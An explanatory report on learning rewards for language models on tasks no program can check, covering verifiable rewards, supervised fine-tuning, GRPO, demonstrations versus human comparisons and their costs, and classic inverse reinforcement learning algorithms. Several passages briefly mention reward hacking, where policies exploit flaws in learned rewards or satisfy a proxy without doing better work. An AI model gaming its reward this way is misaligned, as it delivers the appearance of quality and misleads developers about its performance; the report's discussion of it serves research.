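# Learning rewards from demonstrations and from feedback when answers cannot be checked automatically

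## Training a model when no program can check its answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and updating it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have relied on it heavily since late 2024, mostly for mathematics and programming, where a short program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. No program can do this for most writing tasks. Researchers can still get a score in two broad ways. They can infer one from examples of expert work, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, or build one from judgments of the model's own answers.

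### Policies, rewards and verifiers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model gives every possible answer to a prompt a probability. In reinforcement learning, this rule for assigning probabilities is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize a number called the reward.

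Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, uses the prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" Suppose the policy produces four answers, ending in 77, 77, 78 and 58. A few lines of code extract the last number from each, compare it with the correct answer, 77, and return rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The update then raises the probability of the first two answers and lowers that of the others.

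A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is correct, and training a model against one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. Its RLVR training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a function could test. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned zero. A verifier can also check answers to prompts that have many correct answers. If the prompt asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the model's code on inputs with known outputs and rewards any program that passes.

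In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this simple recipe to a base model without first showing it any worked solutions. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward covered only the final answer and the format, so the policy could reach the answer by any route. The reward also took almost no compute and was hard to earn without a correct answer, which made it possible to train for 10,400 steps. Guo and colleagues did not use learned rewards for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large training runs.

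The same model was weak at writing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, where a verifier can check answers, a developer may also care about style, consistency or length, and someone still has to decide how much each should count.

### What a verifier would have to decide

A program can check that a condolence letter to a colleague is under 200 words and spells the name of the colleague's late father correctly, but it can't decide whether the letter would comfort the colleague. That depends on whether its phrases will read as warm or stock, and on how well the two people know each other, since a letter that is right from an old friend might be presumptuous from a new manager.

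A story's resemblance to good work is poor evidence of its quality, because readers want something they haven't read before. Traditional automatic scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the short runs of words that a text shares with a reference text, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that these scores miss coherence and originality. The usual alternative is human readers, who are slow and expensive and often disagree with each other.

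A grant abstract is hard to check automatically even though funders publish criteria, because a verifier would have to determine whether the question is worth the money, whether the method could answer it, and whether the abstract promises more than the project can deliver. The funder eventually accepts or rejects the application, but that decision comes months later and also depends on the rest of the application, that year's budget and the competing applications.

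Readers also disagree with each other, a problem that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states formally. A deterministic verifier always returns the same reward for a given prompt and answer, whereas a reward based on people's preferences depends on who is asked. The variance of this noise is proportional to how much people irreducibly disagree. Averaging over more people reduces the noise, but if they want different letters, the average may correspond to a letter that none of them wanted.

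Models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, which *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) links to the popular label "AI slop".

### Checkable results, references, and neither

Researchers usually divide tasks into two kinds. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), for instance, calls a task verifiable when its answers can be measured against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective. Dividing tasks into three kinds helps when choosing a reward.

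Simple rules are enough to score answers with a checkable result, such as a number or a program that passes its tests.

For others, an expert has written a reference answer, but comparing an answer with it takes some understanding. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) includes mathematics problems where it takes reasoning to see that two differently written answers are equivalent, and it gives a language model the reference to grade against. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked beyond mathematics to medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education, and found that different language models largely agreed on whether an answer was right when they had an expert's reference. Long answers are harder to grade this way. According to *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), efforts to carry RLVR into broader domains had used answers of about ten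 words. A reference that short nearly fixes the answer, whereas a good answer of three hundred words may share little of the reference's wording.

The letter, the story and the abstract have neither a checkable result nor a reference. A skilled writer's letter can't serve as the reference, because a letter that differs from it usually isn't wrong, as an answer that differs from the reference diagnosis would be. The skilled writer's letter is a demonstration. It is evidence of what good work looks like, and turning that evidence into a score takes a further inference.

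Some open-ended tasks can be made checkable. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) recasts them as multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check which option the model picked. This rewards the model for recognising a better answer, and how much that skill carries over to writing one is a separate question. When no such reformulation is possible, every available reward is a proxy for quality (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026), and a policy can satisfy a proxy without getting better at the task.

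### A decision process with the reward missing

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for acting in steps. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition rule, which determines the state that follows an action, appends the token to the text. In the paper's example, the text starts as "The color of the sky". The policy, which is the language model, picks "is", so the state becomes "The color of the sky is". The policy then picks "blue", and the process stops. The framework also includes a distribution of starting prompts and a discount factor that sets how strongly to favour shorter answers.

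The reward is the one part that nobody can write down. Sun and van der Schaar argue that this is true even in mathematics, because someone has to supply the answer key. On their view, a proof and a condolence letter differ in how easily and reliably data can stand in for the missing reward.

The transition rule for text is known exactly and takes almost no computation to apply, whereas a robot's next state depends on friction, weight and obstacles, and trying out actions is slow. A developer working with text can therefore sample as many complete answers from the policy as the computing budget allows. This makes it practical to compare the policy's answers with an expert's or have a judge evaluate them.

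### Copying the expert token by token

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to train on them directly, without a reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the policy π to raise the probability of every token in each expert answer, given the prompt and the expert's preceding tokens. It maximises the sum of log π(next token | prompt, expert's text so far). Robotics researchers call the same procedure behaviour cloning.

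The weakness is that during training the policy always continues from text an expert wrote, but in use it must continue from its own. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how many errors this can cause. Suppose a task lasts T steps and the policy errs with probability ε at each step when it continues from the expert's states. In the worst case, a single error puts the policy somewhere no demonstration covers, and every later step goes wrong as well. An error at step t then leads to errors at the remaining T − t steps, and summing ε(T − t) over all steps gives a total of order T²ε. If errors didn't spread, the total would be Tε. For a 500-token answer and an error rate of one in a thousand, the worst-case bound is 250 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.5 if errors didn't spread.

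Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how to get back to linear growth. In their algorithm, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on the accumulated corrections. The bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small, but if a mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger worked for a racing game and for Super Mario Bros. Applying it to prose would require a skilled writer to supply the next word at every point in the model's flawed drafts, which few writers would agree to do.

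T²ε is a worst case, so it is less clear than the formula suggests how much of this applies to language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, error need not grow with length at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the model can represent the expert exactly. The second condition is demanding, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that without it, error can grow with length again. Even when some available model is close to the expert, the one that training finds can get worse as the text gets longer, and no objective that adds up losses token by token fully avoids this problem.

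Human writing probably falls on the unfavourable side of that condition. One cause that Rohatgi and colleagues list is an expert who acts on information the learner doesn't have. For example, someone who writes a good condolence letter knew the dead man, while the model has only the prompt.

SFT has a second limit, which applies to answers of any length. It raises the probability of what the expert wrote but carries no information about which departures matter. If a model writes "saddened" instead of "sorry" or gets the father's name wrong, SFT treats both as tokens the expert didn't use. A reward can score them differently. It also applies to answers the policy wrote, including their mistakes, so training covers the states the policy reaches.

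### Optimising a reward once there is one

Two pieces of machinery recur whatever the source of the reward. The first is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the model it started from. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability) over answers drawn from the policy. If the policy now gives an answer 8% of the time and the starting model gave it 1% of the time, that answer contributes log 8, or about 2.1, and β sets the price per unit. The penalty helps to preserve the starting model's fluency and general skills. With a learned reward it also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward's scores mean something.

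Evidence is mixed on how strongly to penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model, so the penalty is a setting to test rather than a fixed part of the method. In *Tulu 3*'s experiments, a lower β (a weaker penalty) let the policy drift further and usually reduced average scores across benchmarks, even with a verifier supplying the reward. Guo and colleagues set β at 0.001 and replaced the starting model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not build up over the whole run. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that, once training had gone on for a while, results were better with the penalty switched off.

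The other piece is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Any such algorithm needs to know whether a reward is good or bad for the prompt in question. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the expected reward. GRPO saves that memory by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. Answer i gets the advantage

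Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and the update pushes every token of that answer up or down according to Aᵢ, within a cap on how far one update can go. The four sums above, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Had only one been right, its advantage would have been about +1.7, since a rare success gets a harder push. Had all four been right, the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question.

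The formula works with any reward, but its effects differ when answers can't be checked. If a grader scores every answer to a prompt too high by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the error. But the formula can magnify small differences between scores. If a grader gives four condolence letters 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9 out of ten, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, a wider spread than between the right and wrong sums. The update changes the policy just as much even if the tenth of a point came from noise or a slight bias toward longer letters.

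### Two sources of a learned reward

The reward has to be learned, either from demonstrations or from feedback. With demonstrations, the learner looks for a reward under which the expert's answers are the best or most likely choice. Recent work on language models often does this by training a critic to tell expert answers from the policy's. Feedback is given on answers the policy has already produced, and can be people's comparisons, which train a reward model, or a language-model judge's scores against a written rubric. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a current system that uses rule-based verifiers and test cases where they work and grades the rest against rubrics, with GRPO as the optimiser.

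Developers trust such rewards less than they trust verifiers, and train on them for less time. For general prompts, Guo and colleagues used a reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons made by a language model. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training could lead to reward hacking, where the policy exploits a flaw in the reward instead of doing better work.

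Sun and van der Schaar also count learning from human preferences as inverse reinforcement learning, because it too infers an underlying objective from human behaviour. That usage is reasonable, but this report reserves the term for learning from demonstrations, since demonstrations and feedback require different resources to collect and go wrong in different ways.

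## Deciding whether to collect demonstrations or judgments

Before training begins, a developer has to decide whether to pay people to write good answers or to judge the model's answers. Both provide evidence about the same unknown reward, so it helps to compare how much each would narrow down what that reward could be and how much each would cost.

### Evidence as a choice from a set of options

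Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one model for most of the ways people reveal what they want. A person has a set of options C and picks option c with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) ÷ Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Psychologists and economists have long used this rule, known as Boltzmann rationality. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options, and has nothing to do with the β that sets the price of the KL penalty. At β = 0 the person picks at random. At β = 1, an option worth one point more is 2.7 times as likely, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues justify the rule by supposing that we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average. The distribution that assumes nothing further is this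 one, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

Kinds of evidence differ in the options a person chooses from. In a comparison, the options are the two answers on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the answers the person could have given, which nobody lists. Switching off a robot is also a choice, because the person could have let it carry on, so whatever it was about to do was probably worse than standing still. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) works out the options for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, where the options are the points on the scale.

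Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options a person chose from are not listed, a wrong guess about them can make the inferred reward wrong. Suppose a writer's condolence letter leaves out the jokes the dead man used to tell. Under the formula, the omission is evidence that she thought the letter was better without them, but she may never have heard them.

### What one demonstration or one comparison can reveal

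Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and two hypotheses about the reward. Under hypothesis 1, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and under hypothesis 2, they are 2, 0 and 1. Both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, and β is 1.

Suppose an expert demonstrates A. Under hypothesis 1, the probability of that choice is e² ÷ (e² + e + 1), or about 67%. Hypothesis 2 gives the same probability, because it only swaps the scores of the other two options. The odds between the hypotheses stay even, because the demonstration shows only that A is good, which both hypotheses already implied.

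Now someone compares B with C and prefers B. Hypothesis 1 gives this a probability of e ÷ (e + 1), or 73%, and hypothesis 2 gives it 27%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hypothesis 1 rises from 50% to 73%. If the policy can already produce A every time, the order of B and C hardly matters. If it mostly produces B and C, as a policy early in training might, the reward needs to rank them correctly.

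Demonstrations work better than judgments when the goal is to learn which answer is best. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, each equally likely to be the best, and an expert who never errs. Her demonstration identifies the best answer, which gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information. A comparison of two answers has two possible outcomes and gives at most 1 bit, so learning as much would take at least seven comparisons. If the answers' scores are unrelated, finding the best one by comparing pairs takes 99 comparisons.

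These figures are upper limits. How much the learner learns from a piece of evidence depends on what it already knows and how often the person makes mistakes. Researchers have tested both factors in simulation.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues used eight gridworlds, maps of 25 by 25 squares that a simulated robot crosses from a start to a goal. Each of the 50 true rewards was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values of the squares on the route, and the algorithm had to recover the three weights. It could request ten demonstrations, ten comparisons, or ten of whichever kind looked more useful at each step, always choosing the query it expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. It made its queries on four of the maps, and the learned reward was tested on the other four.

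Demonstrations quickly ruled out many candidate reward functions but then added little. Comparisons worked more slowly but produced a more precise final estimate. When the algorithm could use both, it chose demonstrations early and comparisons later, which gave it both the fast start and the precision. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports a similar benefit in four simulated control tasks, where adding a single demonstration to 15 comparisons worked better than using the comparisons alone. The benefit was largest when the algorithm had seen only a few comparisons.

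Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, explain the pattern geometrically. A demonstration implies that the expert's route is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, so it imposes many constraints at once, while a comparison imposes one. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards. With unlimited data the order reversed, and the paper proves that comparisons then always leave a smaller region than demonstrations, because demonstrations never show which of two mediocre routes is better.

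Part of that proof doesn't apply to language models, because it allows comparisons between routes with different starting points, whereas annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. The paper puts comparisons between routes with the same starting point in a separate category, called corrections. In its worked example, unlimited corrections also narrowed down the possible rewards further than unlimited demonstrations did, so a weaker form of the conclusion probably still holds.

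The choice of pairs also matters. In one of Larian and colleagues' environments, the main thing to learn was to avoid lava, but two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in whether they touched it, so many of the comparisons were uninformative. Similarly, if both condolence letters spell the father's name correctly, preferring one provides no evidence about how much a misspelling matters.

All of these simulations make the learner's task easier. The reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, and in Jeon and colleagues' experiment the simulated person never made a mistake.

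### When the person makes mistakes

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption of a perfect demonstrator. Using 10-by-10 grids with four colours of tile and 1,000 candidate rewards, they calculated how much information about the reward the best available query of each kind would give at different values of β. Demonstrations gave the most information when the person was reliable (high β), and comparisons did when the person was unreliable (low β), even though β was the same for both tasks. In a separate, simplified example, the switch came at a β of about 1.

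An unreliable demonstrator chooses almost at random from everything she could have done, and most of those options reveal little about what she wants. A comparison can limit her to two options, selected so that either answer tells us something about what she wants. This is an argument against paying people to write answers in a field they don't know well, and against always starting with demonstrations.

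The learner also has to assume a value for β, and assuming too high a value does more harm than assuming too low a one. Suppose hypothesis 1 above is true, but the annotator mistakenly prefers C to B. With β set to 1, the probability of hypothesis 1 falls from 50% to 27%. With β set to 5, it falls to 0.7%, and undoing that one mistake would take a lot of correct evidence. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability the true reward assigns to a mistaken choice shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

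They then tried this with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers estimated each person's β from four of the rewards and tested on the fifth. Compared with assuming β = 1, this improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34). The improvement was clearest when the algorithm chose whether to request a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001). The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard. The marker moved six squares a second and kept sliding if the player did nothing, while comparisons had no time limit. So the study supports measuring reliability separately for each task, but it can't show which task people usually do better.

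Estimating β this way requires people to pursue a reward that the researcher already knows. For written answers, a rough substitute might be a set of answer pairs on whose ranking experts already agree.

### What a judgment costs and how much it tells

Sun and van der Schaar argue that annotators are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one, and that collecting ideal answers from users at scale is too expensive. In the terms above, the same person may have a higher β when comparing answers than when writing them.

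Recent papers give some prices. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated the price of a human comparison by dividing what a 2022 project paid crowdworkers by the number of items collected. They also measured the cost of having language models write and label the pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models, gives the cost of its own annotators, who took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) quote older figures for human work and report what they paid to use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

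| Evidence | Who produced it | Cost per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Crowdworkers | $1.30–1.55 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Comparison | Trained annotators | $0.10–0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Comparison | Commercial annotation service | $0.67 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Comparison | Language models, including writing both answers | $0.01–0.02 | Banerjee and colleagues |
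| Comparison | GPT-4o | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Written answer | People | $0.50–1.00 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Written answer | GPT-4o | $0.0023 | Raghavendra and colleagues |

The figure for human-written answers dates from 2021 and is too low to cover expert work. A professional writer who charges $60 an hour and spends half an hour on a condolence letter costs $30 per demonstration, about the price of 23 comparisons at $1.30 each.

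Whether 23 comparisons are worth more than the letter depends on how noisy they are. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that two of its authors independently judged 50 pairs of answers for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the pairs when judging helpfulness but only 60% when judging summaries. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.21 for summaries. With 50 pairs, either percentage could easily be off by ten points.

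Annotator agreement gives a rough estimate of how much information a comparison carries. If every pair has a better answer and each annotator independently finds it with the same probability, the 80% agreement for helpfulness implies that each annotator is right 89% of the time and that a comparison carries at most about 0.49 bits. The 60% agreement for summaries implies that each is right 72% of the time and that a comparison carries at most about 0.15 bits. At $1.30 per comparison, a bit costs about $2.60 for helpfulness and $8.70 for summaries. To match the helpfulness price, the $30 letter would have to carry about 11 bits, as much as a perfect choice among some 2,600 equally likely answers. There are far more possible letters than that, but most of the differences between them don't affect quality.

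Jeon and colleagues point out that the rule for choosing the next query can easily include costs. Including them would require this calculation, which nobody seems to have done for expert writing.

### What a fixed budget buys

Raghavendra and colleagues split a fixed number of examples, from 100 to 20,000, between written answers and comparisons. They tested language models with under 10 billion parameters on four tasks. Below about 1,000 examples, using only written answers worked best. With more examples, making most of them comparisons worked better. On three of the tasks, a set of 5,000 examples that was one-quarter written answers did as well as a set of 20,000 that was three-quarters written answers. Using only comparisons worked badly, especially in mathematics, where the model first needed some examples of step-by-step working.

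This resembles the gridworld result, but the cause may be different. Raghavendra and colleagues used the written answers for SFT, which trained the model to imitate them, and did not infer a reward from them. Their experiment is good evidence about which data to buy for that kind of training, but weaker evidence about how much one could have learned about the reward from the same answers.

Banerjee and colleagues tested human against synthetic comparisons at equal dollar budgets. At the paper's prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness. At every matched budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well. Human data overtook synthetic data only on helpfulness, for two of the three models, and only at $13,000. A small amount of human data could also make a model worse. With about 300 human comparisons of summaries, one model's win rate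 against reference summaries fell from 41% to 21%, and it recovered only with around 6,000.

This result does not settle how useful human judgments are, for two reasons. First, the win rates are based on a language model's judgments, although it agreed with the two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. Second, each model began with SFT on the winning answers, which in the synthetic data came from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Some of the gain probably came from copying that model's answers rather than from the judgments.

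### Answers that nobody has sampled

A judge can only compare the answers they are shown. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which one author supplied four demonstrations of the writing they wanted and also judged 500 pairs of answers sampled from a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the 500 comparisons worked less well than training on the four demonstrations. The samples were all so far from the desired style that preferring one over another revealed little about it. Training the model on the demonstrations before sampling brought the answers closer to that style, but it would still have taken more than 500 comparisons to match the result from the four demonstrations.

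The ratio of 4 to 500 comes from one person's taste, tested on 20 pairs of outputs, so it may not hold in general. The explanation for it is more convincing. If the policy never writes a letter that recalls something particular about the dead man, comparing its letters can't reveal that readers would value such a detail.

People don't always have to write demonstrations from scratch. Shaikh and colleagues asked 16 people for sample emails and let them start from a GPT-4 draft. On average, the participants changed nearly half of the text, which suggests that they weren't simply approving the drafts. The researchers also used seven existing emails, blog posts or news articles from each of 20 other writers. Their method won an average of 77% of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged which text sounded more like the author. This measures resemblance, not quality, but it shows that a few existing texts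 can be enough to convey a style.

Archives can make demonstrations much easier to collect than judgments. For example, a funder may hold thousands of successful grant abstracts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a reward from such examples when nobody has collected any preferences. But an archive rarely records what the writer knew or why the funder said yes. Many different rewards would also explain the same archive, and adding more examples of the same kind may not solve this problem.

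### Doing better than the expert

Demonstrations may be enough to train a policy that writes as well as a good professional. They are less suited to training one that writes better, because a reward inferred from them tends to rate the expert's own answers near the top. Readers can often recognise a story better than any they could write, so their preferences can help a policy surpass the demonstrator, which Sun and van der Schaar cite as a reason for collecting them.

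Demonstrations don't rule it out. If several experts write good abstracts with different flaws, a reward for what the abstracts have in common could score a flawless one higher than any of them. Shaikh and colleagues prove that their policy will beat the demonstrator on average if

(best achievable − demonstrator's average reward) > α × [KL(policy ‖ optimal policy) − KL(policy ‖ starting model)],

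where "best achievable" is the optimal policy's reward after the KL penalty and α is the price of that penalty. Roughly, the demonstrator must leave room for improvement, and the policy must have ended up close enough to the optimum relative to its distance from where it started. Checking the condition requires the true reward, which is the thing nobody has. A team that wants to surpass its experts will therefore need some judgments of the policy's answers anyway, if only to find out whether it has succeeded.

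## Inferring a reward from demonstrations: the basic algorithms

Between 2000 and 2017, researchers developed the main methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations, working mostly with gridworlds, car routes and simulated robots. Each method fixed a fault in an earlier one, and a small example shows most of these faults. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the only features that matter are whether an answer is polite and whether it is short.

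| Answer | Polite | Short | Share of the experts' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 10% |

### Rewards that make the expert optimal

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three algorithms, all of which assume that the expert acts optimally. Under this assumption, the reward for her choice must be at least as high as the reward for any alternative. If she always writes A rather than B or C, then r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(A) ≥ r(C).

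In a task with many steps, an action also has to be judged by what it leads to. The condition then becomes, for every alternative action a,

(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, I is the identity matrix, and P_E and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's action and under a. The product (I − γP_E)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the expert collects from each state onwards. So the condition says that, on average, the expert's action leads somewhere at least as valuable as action a does.

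A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this for any expert, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose, among the rewards that qualify, one that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives by the widest margin. All the conditions are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find it. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the expert always writes A, this method gives A a reward of 1 and B and C a reward of 0. The margin is a heuristic, though, since nothing the expert did implies that B and C are equally bad.

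The experts in the table are harder to handle because they write all three answers. If we assume they always choose optimally, all three answers must have the same reward. With one weight for politeness and one for shortness, that requires polite + short = polite = short, so both weights are zero, which gives the useless reward again.

### Matching the expert's average features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a more modest goal than identifying the expert's true reward. They looked for a policy that does as well as the expert on that reward.

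The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy's average reward depends only on its average features. For example, if the experts' answers average 0.9 for politeness and 0.7 for shortness, their average reward is 0.9 × w_polite + 0.7 × w_short, and any policy with the same averages gets the same average reward, whatever the weights are. If a policy's averages are within a distance ε of the experts', its average reward is within ε of theirs, provided the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1.

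The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats these steps:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is below ε.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.

Suppose the first policy picks among the three answers at random, which gives averages of (0.67, 0.67). The first weights are then about (0.99, 0.14), and the best answer under them is A. Always writing A gives averages of (1, 1), which is too polite and much too short. The next weights are (0.71, −0.71), under which B is best. The algorithm can stop once it adds the policy of always writing B, because a mixture of the three policies matches the experts' averages. The mixture uses the random policy 30% of the time, the always-A policy 50% of the time and the always-B policy 20%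 of the time.

The mixture produces A, B and C exactly as often as the experts do, but the reward weights poorly reflect what the experts like. The last set of weights penalises short answers, even though the experts write A twice as often as B and A differs from B only in being short. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that their guarantee covers the policy and not the reward.

The guarantee also specifies how much data is enough. With k features, the policy comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

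2k ÷ (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k ÷ δ).

The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible states, which helps with text. If a whole answer is treated as a single step (γ = 0), the formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations for two features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. This is a worst-case figure, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that meant hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm learned all five. In the nasty style, the learned driver was in collision 13% of the time, against 12% in the demonstration. The experiment had no true reward to measure against, so the researchers judged the results by watching. They also chose by inspection which of the policies from 30 rounds to keep.

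For writing, the hard part is listing the features. Few people could list the ones that make a condolence letter comforting. If the true reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the listed features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error.

### Maximum entropy

When there are more answers than the features can tell apart, many policies, or mixtures of policies, can have the same feature averages. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns whichever mixture it reaches. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the policy or mixture with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability as evenly as the averages allow, because any other choice would favour some answers without any basis in the features.

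To find it, maximise −Σ P(i) log P(i) over all answers i, subject to two constraints: the average features Σ P(i)f(i) must equal the experts', and the probabilities must sum to 1. Attach a multiplier θ to each feature's constraint, and set the derivative with respect to P(i) to zero:

−log P(i) − 1 + θ·f(i) + constant = 0.

Rearranging gives

P(i) = exp(θ·f(i)) ÷ Z, where Z = Σ exp(θ·f(j)).

The multipliers act as reward weights, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. This is Jeon and colleagues' Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and every possible answer as an option, so it allows for imperfect experts.

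The remaining task is to find θ. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is θ·f_E − log Z, where f_E stands for the experts' average features. The derivative of log Z is the average of the features under the policy, so

gradient = experts' average features − policy's average features.

If the experts' answers are more polite on average than the policy's, the weight on politeness goes up. When the averages match, the gradient is zero and training stops.

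In the example, both weights start at zero, so the policy writes each answer a third of the time and its answers average (0.67, 0.67). The first gradient is (0.9, 0.7) − (0.67, 0.67) = (0.23, 0.03). After one step of size 1, the policy writes A, B and C 36%, 35% and 29% of the time, and the gradient becomes (0.19, 0.05). The shortness component has grown slightly because favouring polite answers has also made the long answer B more common.

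After several dozen more steps, the weights settle at ln 6 = 1.79 for politeness and ln 2 = 0.69 for shortness. Exponentiating the rewards gives 12 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C. Dividing by their sum, 20, gives 60%, 30% and 10%, which are exactly the experts' frequencies. With these weights, being short doubles an answer's probability and being polite multiplies it by six.

The match is exact only because there are three possible answers. Suppose a fourth, D, is neither polite nor short, and the experts never write it. The weights become ln 9 = 2.20 for politeness and 0.85 for shortness, and the policy writes the four answers 63%, 27%, 7% and 3% of the time. The averages still match, but the policy sometimes writes D because no combination of the two weights can rule it out. Adding a feature such as "rude and long" would fix this. If every answer had its own feature, its reward would be the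 logarithm of how often the experts wrote it, and the method would amount to copying them.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. They described the map's more than 300,000 road segments with 22 features, such as speed limits and left turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the method's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. A margin-based method reached 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. The improvement is statistically significant but modest, and the fastest route is already a strong guess for a taxi driver.

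One comparison method used the same exponential but applied it to each action separately, and it reached 77.3%. Suppose two roads leave the start and one later forks, making three equally good routes. The action-by-action method gives the unforked road half the probability and the other two routes a quarter each, while applying the exponential to whole routes gives each a third. For text, the action-by-action version would make an answer more likely just because its opening words leave few good ways to continue.

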